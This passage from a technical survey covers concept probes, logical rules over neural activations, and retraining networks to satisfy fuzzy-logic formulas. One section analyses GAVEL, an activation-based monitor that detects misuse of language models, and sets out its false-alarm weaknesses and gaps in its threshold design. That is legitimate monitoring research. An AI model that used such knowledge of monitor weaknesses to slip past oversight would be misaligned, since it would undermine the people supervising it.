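| Gemma 9B, ActivationReasoning | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 66.4 | 82.7 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 80.0 | 64.4 | 83.7 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 44.2 |

ActivationReasoning has the best results on five-hop problems and on ProverQA's hard problems. On the trains, Llama did clearly better with sampled reasoning, but Helff and colleagues report that this method used about 11 million tokens, compared with about 2,000 for ActivationReasoning. The other models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gaps may be smaller with current ones.

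On the train task with named colours, ActivationReasoning detected the colours correctly in every case on Llama, but Llama named the right country only 74.7% of the time. It was right on 5% of the Nigerian trains and none of the Austrian ones. The solver should have found the right country from the correct colours, so most of these errors probably arose when the system tried to steer the model's answer towards the solver's conclusion.

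The printed rules can't be the whole procedure either, because they ignore the order of the cars. The conditions "blue and white and red" for France and "red and white and blue" for the Netherlands are logically equivalent, so both rules apply to the same trains. The system still got at least 90% of the trains from both countries right when the colours were named, so it must use the order in some way.

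Accuracy on PrOntoQA also depends heavily on the strength of the push. With Gemma and one-hop questions, it was 93.6% at a strength of 0.4, but 32.7% at 0.2 and 34.4% at 0.6. The solver's conclusion doesn't depend on the strength, so these figures measure whether Gemma repeats the conclusion. Guessing between "true" and "false" would give about 50%, so the two lower scores suggest that Gemma often produced neither word. Accuracy also rose from 38% with three features per concept to 94% with seven. These results seem inconsistent with Helff and colleagues' description of the method as stable across a broad range of settings.

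Their fourth test uses BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and self-harm. The rules only say that each kind is unsafe. A baseline that used the most active feature for each kind of harm had a balanced accuracy of 57.9%. ActivationReasoning reached 73.4% with single features, 79.2% with several and 83.0% with decision trees. The rules are the same in each case, so the gains from single features to decision trees come from better detection rather than from reasoning. The decision trees still reached only 62.0% for misinformation and 64.8% for non-violent unethical behaviour.

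### Detectors for what the model is doing

Users of a sparse autoencoder are limited to the features it happens to have learned. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) calls this lack of control very problematic where trust matters, and proposes reusable collections of examples that anyone can use to train probes for any model. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) takes a similar approach to detecting misuse of language models.

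Their concepts, which they call cognitive elements, describe what a model is doing or writing about. The 23 elements fall into four groups: instructions to the user, such as "click"; tasks, such as "create content"; behaviour, such as "threaten"; and topics, such as "taxation". For each element, they had GPT-4.1 write 300 short examples. They then asked the monitored model to revise each example while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote.

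The detector is a small recurrent network that processes the activations in order, five tokens at a time. It gives each element its own probability, so several can be high at once. Because it is nonlinear, it is more capable than an ordinary probe of computing a concept itself instead of reading it from the model.

Each training example is labelled with a single element. This keeps the work manageable, since 23 elements form 253 pairs and many more larger groups. But a threat about taxes may then count as a threat and as a negative example of "taxation". Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that the detector still copes with overlaps, because 54% of dialogues contained tokens with several elements above their thresholds. This shows that the detector reports overlaps, but checking whether those reports are correct would require tokens that people have labelled with every element present.

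To combine detections over time, GAVEL keeps a presence vector with one entry per element. An entry is 1 if the element passed its threshold at any token in a window, and 0 otherwise. In the experiments the window was usually the whole conversation. Rules are Boolean formulas over these entries, as in the rule for phishing messages, which trick people into revealing information or clicking harmful links:

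$$\text{create content} \wedge (\text{click} \vee \text{provide} \vee \text{personal information}).$$

"Click" and "provide" are instructions to the reader, and "personal information" is a topic. Suppose a user asks for an email that claims to come from a bank, every threshold is 0.5, and the detector gives these highest values for each part of the reply:

| Part of the reply | create content | click | provide | personal information | Rule so far |
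|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subject line | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 | false |
| A request to follow a link | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.30 | true |
| A request for a date of birth | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | true |

After the subject line, the formula is 1 ∧ (0 ∨ 0 ∨ 0) = 0. The request to follow a link changes it to 1 ∧ (1 ∨ 0 ∨ 0) = 1, and GAVEL can stop the reply there. The readable version of this rule in *GAVEL* has "grant" instead of "provide". These are different elements, so even a four-part rule needs careful checking.

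The long window creates false alarms. If a user asks for a birthday poem and, an hour later, for help with a spreadsheet, the reply "click Save" completes the phishing rule. Detection errors also accumulate. If errors are independent, a detector that wrongly detects "click" at one token in 10,000 will do so at least once in about 10% of 1,000-token conversations and 39% of 5,000-token conversations. None of the nine rules in the experiments contains "not", so when the window covers the whole conversation, an alarm stays on once triggered.

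### How well GAVEL detected misuse

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and romance scams. GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations for each kind, and 500 harmless conversations on related subjects. The researchers set aside 50 of the misuse conversations for each kind to choose thresholds. The table gives averages over the nine kinds, with Mistral-7B as the monitored model.

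| Method | What it examines | Balanced accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Activations, by element | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Text | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Activation classifier | Activations, by kind of misuse | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Text | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| CAST | Activations, by one direction per kind of misuse | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Google's Perspective | Text | 0.55 | 0.02 |

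Some of these comparisons are not very informative. For example, OpenAI's service was nearly perfect on racist and anti-LGBTQ content but missed the scams, which suggests that it is built for other purposes. The activation classifier is the most similar to GAVEL, because it also uses Mistral's attention outputs, but it learns each kind of misuse as a whole. Its false-alarm rate on phishing was 0.35, while GAVEL's was almost zero.

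One harmless conversation suggests that rules help avoid false alarms. A user asked about SQL, a language for querying databases, and the assistant mentioned that a certain query might return arbitrary results. Every baseline flagged the conversation, but GAVEL's rule, which requires both writing a query and incorrect syntax, did not fire.

The false-alarm rates in the table are less certain than they appear, because *GAVEL* reports different values elsewhere. The rate for racist content is 0.00 in the main comparison but 0.09 and 0.02 in other parts of the paper, and the rate for e-commerce scams is 0.00 in the main comparison but 0.14 and 0.04 in other parts. On everyday material, GAVEL wrongly flagged 0.8% of conversations from DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, and 8.8% of those from UltraChat, a collection of chats with an assistant. The activation classifier flagged 0%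 and 3%, respectively.

If 10 in 10,000 conversations involved misuse, GAVEL would raise about 9 correct alarms and about 880 false ones at its UltraChat false-positive rate. At its DialogueSum rate, it would raise about 80 false alarms.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge the text of the conversations. Averaged over the nine kinds, it caught 94% of the misuse with the definitions behind the rules and 92% without them, compared with 94% for GAVEL. The definitions also raised GPT-4's false-alarm rate for six of the nine kinds, by at most 0.09 for five of them but from 0.00 to 0.30 for elections. The rule for election propaganda is "create content and electoral politics", which a neutral article about how to vote also satisfies, so GPT-4 may have applied the definition as written.

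For misuse that is plain from the text, activations offer no clear gain in accuracy over a capable reader. But monitoring them with GAVEL added only 0.21 milliseconds per token, less than 1% of Mistral's running time. An operator can also see which elements set off an alarm and at which tokens. Although the detectors were trained on English examples, GAVEL caught between 86% and 98% of the misuse in Spanish and Mandarin for the four kinds tested.

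### Thresholds before the logic, or degrees through it

ActivationReasoning and GAVEL turn scores into true or false before applying a rule. *GateWatch* (2026) does the same, using a program to convert a trained classifier into a readable Boolean formula over binary features. The alternative is to carry truth degrees through the rule, as in the queries on images, and apply a cut-off only at the end.

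Take the rule "threaten and taxation", which GAVEL uses for callers who pose as the tax authority, and two conversations with these invented scores:

| | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| threaten | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| taxation | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Both scores cut off at 0.5, then "and" | alarm | no alarm |
| Gödel "and" (minimum) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Product "and" | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.66 |

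Thresholding the scores before combining them flags only conversation 1. Multiplying them ranks conversation 2 higher, and a final cut-off of 0.4 would flag only conversation 2. If the scores are calibrated probabilities and the two concepts are independent, the product gives the correct ranking, and thresholding first flags the conversation that is less likely to be a scam. This happens because thresholding ignores the difference between 0.55 and 0.98, while the smaller difference between 0.45 and 0.55 decides the result.

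With Gödel operators, thresholding before the logic gives the same alarms as thresholding after it for any formula built from "and" and "or". This is because the minimum of two scores exceeds 0.5 exactly when both do, and the maximum exceeds 0.5 exactly when at least one does. The same holds with a separate threshold for each concept, if the user first subtracts each threshold from its concept's score. ActivationReasoning already does this subtraction, so it could keep the remaining evidence and take minima without changing any conclusion. It could then rank its conclusions, although the strengths of different features may not be on a common scale.

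Thresholds let the user tune each detector's cutoff separately, which matters when detectors are poorly calibrated, and trace every alarm to a short list of detections. Rozenfeld and colleagues defend Boolean rules by arguing that safety work needs exact definitions that others can audit. But the rules omit the thresholds, which are also part of the definition.

Carrying truth degrees through the rules preserves the ranking of doubtful cases, but the user has to choose a t-norm and rely more on calibration. If every rule in a chain is completely true, the final conclusion can keep the same truth degree as the first condition, however long the chain is.

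An appendix to *GAVEL* does define a graded score for rules that join *k* elements with "and", the geometric mean of their probabilities:

$$S = (p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_k)^{1/k}.$$

Unlike the plain product, the geometric mean does not shrink just because a rule has more elements, so seven elements at 0.9 still give 0.9. However, it is not a t-norm, because a conjunction can score higher than its weakest element. Rozenfeld and colleagues say that the score drops steeply if any required element is missing. But the drop gets smaller as rules get longer. If one element has 0.1 and the others have 0.95, the score is 0.31 for two elements, 0.45 for three and 0.61 for five. Six of the nine rules also contain "or", for which the paper gives no formula.

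They report that these graded scores separate misuse from harmless conversations almost perfectly, but they do not compare the scores with the Boolean rules at the same false-alarm rate. Helff and colleagues test only the Boolean version and mention probabilistic solvers as a possible extension. The closest direct comparison is by Schwalbe and colleagues, who studied pedestrian detectors and found that most of fuzzy logic's advantage disappeared when each version used its best cut-off.

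### Reading the model or reasoning for it

GAVEL only observes the model. Its rules can stop a reply by raising an alarm, but they do not help the model write it. ActivationReasoning supplies an answer and pushes the model to give it, so its accuracy measures something different from GAVEL's.

On PrOntoQA, Llama and Gemma received the facts as text when they worked alone. With ActivationReasoning, the solver received the facts as rules, and the language model received only the question. A model given "Alex is not fast" but not the fact that Alex is a lempus cannot have derived the answer. The solver derived it, and Helff and colleagues had hand-picked the directions that make the model output "true" or "false". Accuracy stays level from one hop to five because forward chaining makes no mistakes, however many steps it takes.

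They did give the instruction-tuned version of Llama the same rules as a structured list, and it scored between 48% and 51%, no better than guessing. They take this as support for their method. It is also evidence that Llama does not reason the way the rules describe. A more informative comparison would give the solver the words of the question directly, without a language model. PrOntoQA questions have a fixed form, so a short program could probably read them and answer nearly all correctly.

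The trains whose colours are described by comparison do provide some evidence about the models. The word "red" doesn't appear when a car is painted "like a tomato", so the system can recognise the colour only if something in the activations connects tomatoes with redness. It detected the right colour in 93% of cases on Llama and 91% on Gemma, although Gemma's features revealed the yellow of "like a banana" only 12% of the time. These figures concern what the models represent, while the solver again chose the country from the colours.

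To test whether a model follows the steps of a rule, a user would have to give it the facts as text and leave out the solver. The user could then look for "vumpus" and "shumpus" in the activations before the model answers, and change one of them to see whether the answer changes.

In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei (2026) compared a model's activations on reasoning written in ordinary language with its activations on the same reasoning in logical symbols, and looked for directions common to both. Pushing the activations along these directions while the model wrote out its reasoning raised accuracy by up to 11 percentage points on four sets of logic problems. No solver supplied the model's conclusions, so the gain has to come through the model's own reasoning steps. This result is evidence that the directions influence how well the model reasons, but not that the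 model applies any particular rule.

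## Retraining a network to satisfy a formula

Changing a model's activations affects its answer only while the change is applied. For a lasting effect, the user can train the network further to raise a chosen formula's truth degree. This training uses the formula as a constraint instead of a query, and it changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training depends on how the truth degree responds to small changes in the weights, so operators that work well for queries can work badly for training.

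### The objective

The user collects the formulas that the network should satisfy in a knowledge base *K*. The satisfaction level of each formula depends on the weights, written θ, and an aggregator combines the levels into one number. Wagner looks for the weights that maximise it:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \text{Sat}(K; \theta).$$

A computer approaches these weights in small steps. At each step, it calculates how fast the satisfaction level would rise or fall with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that raises the level. These rates form the gradient. For a single weight θᵢ, the rate is

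$$\frac{\partial\, \text{Sat}}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_{P,\,x} \frac{\partial\, \text{Sat}}{\partial P(x)} \cdot \frac{\partial P(x)}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where the sum covers every predicate *P* and every input *x*. The first factor comes from the logic and measures how hard the formula pushes on one truth degree, such as "striped" for one photograph. The second comes from the network and measures how much the weight affects that truth degree.

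Maximising the satisfaction level alone can ruin the network for its original purpose. A classifier that never outputs "zebra" fully satisfies every rule that ends in "then not a zebra". The user can guard against this by including the task loss, which measures errors on labelled examples, and minimising

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\bigl(1 - \text{Sat}(K; \theta)\bigr),$$

where λ sets how much the rules count relative to the labels. Alternatively, the user can write the labels as formulas, such as "for all *x* in this set of zebra photographs, zebra(*x*)", and add them to *K*.

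Formulas in *K* can conflict. For example, the original zebra formula, "if horse-like and striped, then zebra", conflicts with the rule for quaggas, "if horse-like, striped and not black and white, then not zebra". If the probes are certain that a picture shows a striped, horse-like animal that is not black and white, and *z* is the truth degree of "zebra", the strong product implication gives the first formula a truth degree of *z* and the second 1 − *z*. These add up to 1 whatever the label is. If training maximises the sum of the satisfaction levels, as van Krieken and colleagues do, the two formulas therefore have no direct effect on the label. Their sum can rise only if the network detects less of a horse, fewer stripes or more black and white. The user can avoid this conflict by limiting the first formula to black and white animals before adding the second.

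### Which weights may change

Retraining only the last layer is the safest way to preserve the concepts. If the probes use the layer before it, the activations and the probes' outputs stay the same, so retraining can change only the label. But the last layer can use only the information already in the activations. If they do not distinguish brown stripes from black ones, no change to the last layer will separate quaggas from zebras.

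Retraining the earlier layers as well removes this limit. It also changes the activations, so a frozen probe may return a different truth degree for the same photograph. The formula can then change both what the network detects and how it labels photographs.

Training the probes on the formula along with the network can change what the concepts mean. For example, a stripe probe that always returns 0 makes "if striped, then ..." true for every picture, even if the network has not changed. The user can avoid this by freezing the probes during retraining, fitting new ones on the original examples afterwards, and repeating the query with both sets.

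Wagner and d'Avila Garcez allow every predicate to depend on trainable weights, but they don't say which weights they changed in the quagga experiment.

### How the operators divide the correction

A false implication can become true either because its "if" part becomes less true or because its "then" part becomes more true. In the quagga rule, let *A* stand for "horse-like, striped and not black and white" and *B* for "not a zebra". Suppose a picture gets 0.9 for *A* and 0.05 for *B*. The user wants *B* to rise, so that the network stops labelling the picture "zebra". If *A* falls instead, the network keeps the label and stops detecting the animal's features.

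The strong product implication is 1 − *a* + *ab*. At *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.05, its derivative is −(1 − *b*) = −0.95 with respect to *a* and 0.9 with respect to *b*, so training lowers *A* about as strongly as it raises *B*. Other implications divide the correction differently.

| Implication | Truth degree | Push on *A* | Push on *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, strong | 0.145 | −0.95 | +0.90 |
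| Gödel, strong | 0.10 | −1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz, both kinds | 0.15 | −1 | +1 |
| Product, residuated | 0.056 | −0.06 | +1.11 |
| Gödel, residuated | 0.05 | 0 | +1 |

The truth degrees are all low, so any of these operators would give much the same answer to a query. But in training, the strong Gödel implication would act only on the concepts, and the residuated one only on the label.

The pushes in the table act on truth degrees, but training changes the scores behind them, so each push is multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid. That slope is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.048 at 0.05. If *A* and *B* each come from a single sigmoid, the strong product implication therefore pushes the score of *A* down by 0.086 and the score of *B* up by 0.043. In the quagga rule, *A* is itself a conjunction of three concepts. If each has a truth degree of about 0.965, each truth degree gets a push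 of about 0.88 in the direction that makes *A* false. Training can therefore make the rule truer by changing any of the three concepts or the label.

Van Krieken and colleagues give an example of what this can cause. A network gives an object a score of 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black", and the rule is that ravens are black. Training with the strong product implication could change the scores to 0.3 for "raven" and 1 for "black". The score for "black" would rise because the object initially scored fairly high for "raven", but its final "raven" score would be low.

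The residuated implications push mainly on *B*, but van Krieken and colleagues argue against them for other reasons. Their gradient is zero whenever *a* is at most *b*, which is half of all possible pairs. They can also push hard on *B* when *a* is small. An object with 0.1 for "raven" and 0 for "black" is probably neither, yet the Gödel version pushes "black" up with a gradient of 1 and the product version with a gradient of 10.

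A guarded quantifier gives the user more control. If the user selects the pictures that satisfy *A* once, before training, and applies "not a zebra" only to those, the rule does not directly change *A*. Training can still change the concepts indirectly if the earlier layers are also trained, but changing them no longer helps satisfy the formula.

### One rule, many possible corrections

Longer formulas spread the correction over many facts. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a picture with two objects and the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. The network gives 0.9 to "object 1 is a chair", 0.95 to "object 2 is part of object 1", 0.5 to "object 2 is a cushion" and 0.1 to "object 2 is an armrest". With product operators, the rule has a truth degree of 0.61.

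| Fact | Truth degree | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Object 2 is a cushion | 0.5 | +0.77 |
| Object 2 is an armrest | 0.1 | +0.43 |
| Object 1 is a chair | 0.9 | −0.43 |
| Object 2 is part of object 1 | 0.95 | −0.40 |
| Object 1 is part of itself | 0.001 | −0.50 |

The strongest push is on "cushion", which a person would probably correct first. The second strongest is on a claim that the network already scores close to 0. The strong product implication pushes hard on the "if" part wherever the "then" part is false, even if the "if" part is already close to 0. The sigmoid's slope is only 0.001 at that point, which reduces the effect.

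The aggregator determines how the gradient is distributed over the pictures. With the minimum, only the picture with the lowest truth degree gets a gradient, and that picture may be a genuine exception, such as the raven covered in red paint. The ordinary mean gives every picture's truth degree the same gradient. With the error mean at *p* = 2, the gradient is proportional to the picture's error, so teapots that satisfy a zebra rule vacuously get none, although they inflate a query's score. The Łukasiewicz aggregator is nearly useless for training because, for *n* pictures, only one in *n*! of the possible combinations of truth degrees gives any gradient. For ten pictures, that is one in 3.6 million. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) concludes that the most effective aggregator for "for all" is the sum of the logarithms, which gives a picture with a truth degree of 0.1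 a gradient ten times as large as one with a truth degree of 1.

Van Krieken and colleagues also compared the operators in experiments on handwritten digits, using rules to help a network learn from unlabelled images. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* reports that training with the residuated Gödel and product implications did worse than training on the labelled images alone. The best results came from a modified version of the strong product implication, which passes its value through a sigmoid so that training changes the network less where the rule already holds. Much of the useful correction came from lowering the truth value of the rule's "if" part.

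That last result doesn't apply to concept probes. In the digit experiments, the network was still learning both parts of each rule, and most inputs did not satisfy the "if" part, so lowering its truth value was usually right. A user who retrains GoogLeNet starts with probes that already detect stripes well, and lowering the truth value of "striped" for a striped animal makes the network worse.

Van Krieken and colleagues got their largest improvements from combinations of operators that break the usual logical laws. The best operators for training may therefore be poor for querying. A user can train with one set of operators and query with another, as long as the queries before and after training use the same set.

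### The quagga experiment

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez retrained GoogLeNet with the rule

$$\forall x:\ \text{horselike}(x) \wedge \text{striped}(x) \wedge \neg\text{blackwhite}(x) \rightarrow \neg\text{zebra}(x).$$

The rule's satisfaction level rose from 0.09 to 0.94 in five iterations. Afterwards, the truth degree for the quagga picture was 0.08 for "zebra" and 0.97 for "horse-like and striped". Retraining therefore corrected the label, as intended, even though the strong product implication also pushes the concepts' truth degrees to change. If retraining changed only the last layer, those truth degrees could not have changed.

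The starting value of 0.09 is too low for the error mean at *p* = 2 on an ordinary mixture of pictures, since most of them, including true zebras, satisfy the rule vacuously. The minimum could give 0.09, because one quagga is enough to lower it. For the error mean to give 0.09 with one quagga among 3,000 pictures, *p* would have to be about 85.

The rule may have been scored on the quagga picture alone, but that doesn't quite fit the numbers if only the last layer changed. The rule's initial score of 0.09 means that the truth degrees of its "if" part and of "zebra" had a product of about 0.91, so the "if" part was at least 0.91. Changing only the last layer would not have affected the "if" part, so with "zebra" at 0.08 the rule could reach only about 0.93, even allowing for rounding. The rule could have reached 0.94 only if the set included other pictures or a probe's output changed, perhaps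 for colour.

Another possibility is that the colour probe classified most of the zebra photographs as colourful, for example because of the grass and sky around the animals. To satisfy the rule, the network would then have had to unlearn the zebra label for these photographs.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez do not report GoogLeNet's accuracy after retraining, on zebras or on other labels, or results for any other picture of a quagga, so their numbers are compatible with a very crude change. If the quagga started with 0.95 for "zebra" and training only lowered the constant in the "zebra" score, a reduction of 5.4 would bring the quagga down to 0.08. It would also take a typical zebra from 0.99 to 0.31, so the classifier would miss most zebras and still satisfy the rule.

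Five iterations are enough for a change of that size. Wagner's thesis gives a learning rate of 0.01 with Adam, a training method that initially moves each weight by about that amount per step. If each iteration was one step, the 1,024 weights behind the "zebra" score could each have fallen by about 0.05. With activations averaging 0.5, this would lower the score by about 26. A quick rise in the satisfaction level therefore doesn't show that the correction was precise.

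To check the result, the user could query "if horse-like, striped and black and white, then zebra" on photographs of real zebras before and after retraining. Testing the network on new pictures of quaggas and of horses in brown striped rugs would show whether it had learned the rule or only the one example. Accuracy on the other 999 labels would show whether retraining had made the network worse at classifying other things.

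### Constraints for fairness

The same procedure can constrain a network's outputs without probes. Earlier in 2021, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used it in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI* to reduce differences in how networks treated men and women, or people of different races.

Their first experiment used simulated credit applications. Four hidden factors that did not depend on gender, such as income stability and spending restraint, determined whether an applicant was a good customer. The network saw only reported features, such as job history and late payments, and the reports for women were biased. After ordinary training, they found differences between the genders using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features.

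They then sorted the women and the men into five groups each by customer quality and added one formula for each pair of groups:

$$\forall x \in F_i,\ y \in M_i:\ \text{default}(x) \leftrightarrow \text{default}(y), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 5.$$

Here *Fᵢ* and *Mᵢ* are the women and men of quality *i*, and the double arrow means "if and only if". The knowledge base also included the labels of all applicants, so the network was trained on the data as well as the new formulas. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report that "disparity impact" fell from 0.64 to below 0.001. They define disparate impact as the ratio between two groups' rates of positive predictions, so 1 is fair and 0.001 would be extremely unfair. They probably mean a difference between the groups, for which 0 is fair.

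The second experiment used three public datasets: Adult for predicting income, German for credit risk, and COMPAS for reoffending. The protected attribute was gender in the first two and race in the third. The network had two hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons. The two measures of fairness were demographic parity, which is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, and disparate impact, which is the ratio of those rates and should be at least 0.8 under a common industry rule. Before the constraints were added, the difference was at least 0.03 and the ratio at most 0.4 on every dataset. When positive predictions are rare, the difference can be small even though the ratio is low. For example, rates of 2% and 5% differ by only 0.03 but have a ratio of 0.4.

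Real data has no column for true customer quality, so people were grouped by the network's own predictions. The formula matched the fifth of women with the highest predicted risk to the fifth of men with the highest predicted risk, and so on for the other fifths. After retraining, the networks met the fairness thresholds on all three datasets. Average accuracy was 7.1% higher than with FNNC, another method that trains networks under fairness constraints, although FNNC used larger networks and more tuning. This comparison does not show how much accuracy was lost to the fairness constraints, which would require the accuracy of the same network before they were added.

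As written, the formula also requires more than equal treatment. It pairs every woman in a group with every man in the matching group, so it is fully true only if everyone in both groups gets the same prediction.

| Women predicted to default | Men predicted to default | Pairs with the same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% |

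The fourth row scores higher than the second, although only the second is fair. The journal version, *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, says that averaging over the pairs should make both groups default equally often, but a simple average does not guarantee this. Sorting people into groups of similar risk helps, because most members of each risk group may then get the same prediction anyway.

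Wagner and d'Avila Garcez took initial satisfaction levels below 0.5 as a sign of unfairness. They set *p* to 5, and at that setting, with the error mean, the level falls to 0.5 when only 3% of pairs have different predictions. The perfectly fair first row would score 0.29. The separate fairness measures are therefore much better evidence of fairness than the satisfaction level, before and after retraining.

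These experiments avoid one difficulty of the quagga rule. Gender and race come from the data, so training can satisfy the formula only by changing the predictions, not by changing who counts as a woman. After training, the network also does not need a new applicant's gender or race. But the formulas constrain only the network's predictions, so their success is not evidence that rules over hidden concepts work equally well.

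### Satisfying the rules with the wrong concepts

A network can satisfy a formula by learning concepts that differ from the ones the user had in mind. The journal version discusses this problem, known as a reasoning shortcut, in response to work by Marconato and colleagues. Suppose a network learns "striped" and "horse-like" only from zebra labels and the rule "zebra if and only if striped and horse-like". It could swap the two concepts, so that its "striped" detects horses and its "horse-like" detects stripes. The swap does not change the formula's truth degree on any picture, because the order of the parts in "and" makes no difference. Further training on the rule and the zebra labels would not correct the swap, but training on a few pictures labelled "striped" would.

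Wagner's thesis contains a clear example of such retraining, although he presents it as an experiment on reasoning. A network had to learn who is an ancestor of whom among 17 people. It received 22 facts about parents and a few rules, such as "parents are ancestors". Wagner then added more rules in three rounds of retraining. Precision and recall here refer to the ancestor pairs that the network predicts.

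| Round | Satisfaction level | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

In the first round, the network satisfied its rules completely, its highest satisfaction level, but its accuracy was at its lowest. It predicted about 108 ancestor pairs when only 46 exist, so more than half of its predictions were wrong. Nearly all its facts and rules described who is related to whom, so predicting too many relations barely reduced satisfaction. The rules that improved precision were the ones that excluded relations.

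Wagner got a similar result with a hierarchy of 24 classes, which contains relations such as "a dog is a mammal". With only positive examples, precision was 0.44. After he added the unrelated pairs, precision rose to 1 and recall fell only to 0.93. He could generate these pairs automatically because the hierarchy was complete. A user who retrains an image classifier rarely has a complete hierarchy, so they would usually have to collect counterexamples.

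*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* replies that a person can find shortcuts by reasoning about the formulas and comparing the results with satisfaction levels in the network. Further queries can help. In the ancestor experiment, two rules that excluded relations scored only about 0.37 after the first round, which revealed the problem. But this works only if the user thinks of a formula that the shortcut violates. The user needs labelled examples of the concepts to find a shortcut that satisfies every formula in the knowledge base, such as the swap of "striped" and "horse-like".

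Fitting probes on such examples before retraining gives some protection, because it fixes what "striped" means. But training against a probe can shift a network's representations away from what the probe detects, which makes the probe less reliable afterwards.

### Forgetting

Training a network on a new objective can erase what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez criticise ordinary retraining on new data for this reason. Their own procedure saves the weights after each round and continues from them. This avoids starting from scratch, but the network can still forget because it is a trained network learning something new.

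The procedure offers better protection by adding new formulas to the old knowledge base instead of replacing it, so retraining still penalizes changes that would violate the earlier formulas. In the fairness experiments, the knowledge base included every training label, so the network kept training on its original task throughout. For GoogLeNet, the equivalent would be to include ImageNet pictures for all 1,000 labels. A knowledge base with only the quagga rule would not protect the network's performance on other labels, such as "teapot" or even "zebra".

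Rehearsal preserves only the behavior that the formulas and examples cover. A user who relies on GoogLeNet's activations for something else, such as a probe for "dotted", would need to test that probe again after retraining. Training only the last layer would avoid this, because the activations in earlier layers would not change.

### Other ways to turn a rule into a loss

Fuzzy logic is one of several ways to convert a rule into a quantity that training can improve. DL2, a logic designed for deep learning, measures how badly a network breaks a rule, so 0 means true and there is no upper limit. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) compares its definitions with those of fuzzy logics:

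| Expression | Loss in DL2 |
|---|---|
| *a* ≤ *b* | max(*a* − *b*, 0) |
| *A* and *B* | loss of *A* + loss of *B* |
| *A* or *B* | loss of *A* × loss of *B* |

The difference matters most for "and". Suppose a rule requires two concepts, each with a truth degree of 0.1. With the product "and", the derivative for each concept is the value of the other, so each gets a gradient of only 0.1. Van Krieken and colleagues consider this a poor way to learn, since the gradient is smallest where the rule is most clearly false. In DL2, each concept has its own loss of 0.9 and gets a gradient of size 1.

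The two approaches can coincide for implications. The user can write "if *A*, then *B*" as "*A* is at most 0, or *B* is at least 1". If *A* is 0.9 and *B* is 0.05, the losses for the two parts are 0.9 and 0.95, and DL2 multiplies them to get 0.855. This equals 1 minus the strong product implication, so DL2 divides the correction between *A* and *B* in the same way, and switching to it would not stop a rule from suppressing a concept.

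*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) notes that DL2 can compare any two numbers, whereas fuzzy logics need truth degrees between 0 and 1 and typically have no comparison operators. For concept predicates, the probe's sigmoid already provides the truth degrees. However, according to *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, fuzzy logics have the best-understood algebra of these logics and are the only ones with an interpretation in terms of proofs.

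Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats the truth degrees as probabilities of independent events. It adds up the probability of every combination of true and false that satisfies the rule, and takes the negative logarithm:

$$L = -\log \Pr(\text{the rule is true}).$$

For a rule with 0.9 for *A* and 0.05 for *B*, the satisfying combinations have a total probability of 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145, which again equals the strong product implication. The loss is 1.93, and its gradient is also slightly larger in magnitude for *A* than for *B*. The methods differ when a concept occurs more than once in a formula. Semantic loss still gives the same result for every logically equivalent wording, but long rules have so many combinations that the loss is hard to calculate.

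A loss based on concept vectors can make a network's output less dependent on a concept. Let *S*(*x*) be the derivative of the output along the concept's direction, as in the TCAV score. The user minimises the average of *S*(*x*)² together with the task loss. For Wagner's classifier, which recognised wolves by the snow around them, *S*(*x*) would be the derivative of the "wolf" score along the direction for snow. Unlike a formula about wolves and snow, this penalty could work even on the original training pictures, where the two always occurred together.

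However, such a loss cannot express a rule like the one for quaggas, in which the effect of stripes depends on colour. It also measures only the effect of small changes. In the earlier example, Network C had a derivative of 0 for stripes on zebra photographs, although removing the stripes changed its label. The penalty on those photographs would already be 0, so training would leave the network's dependence on stripes unchanged.
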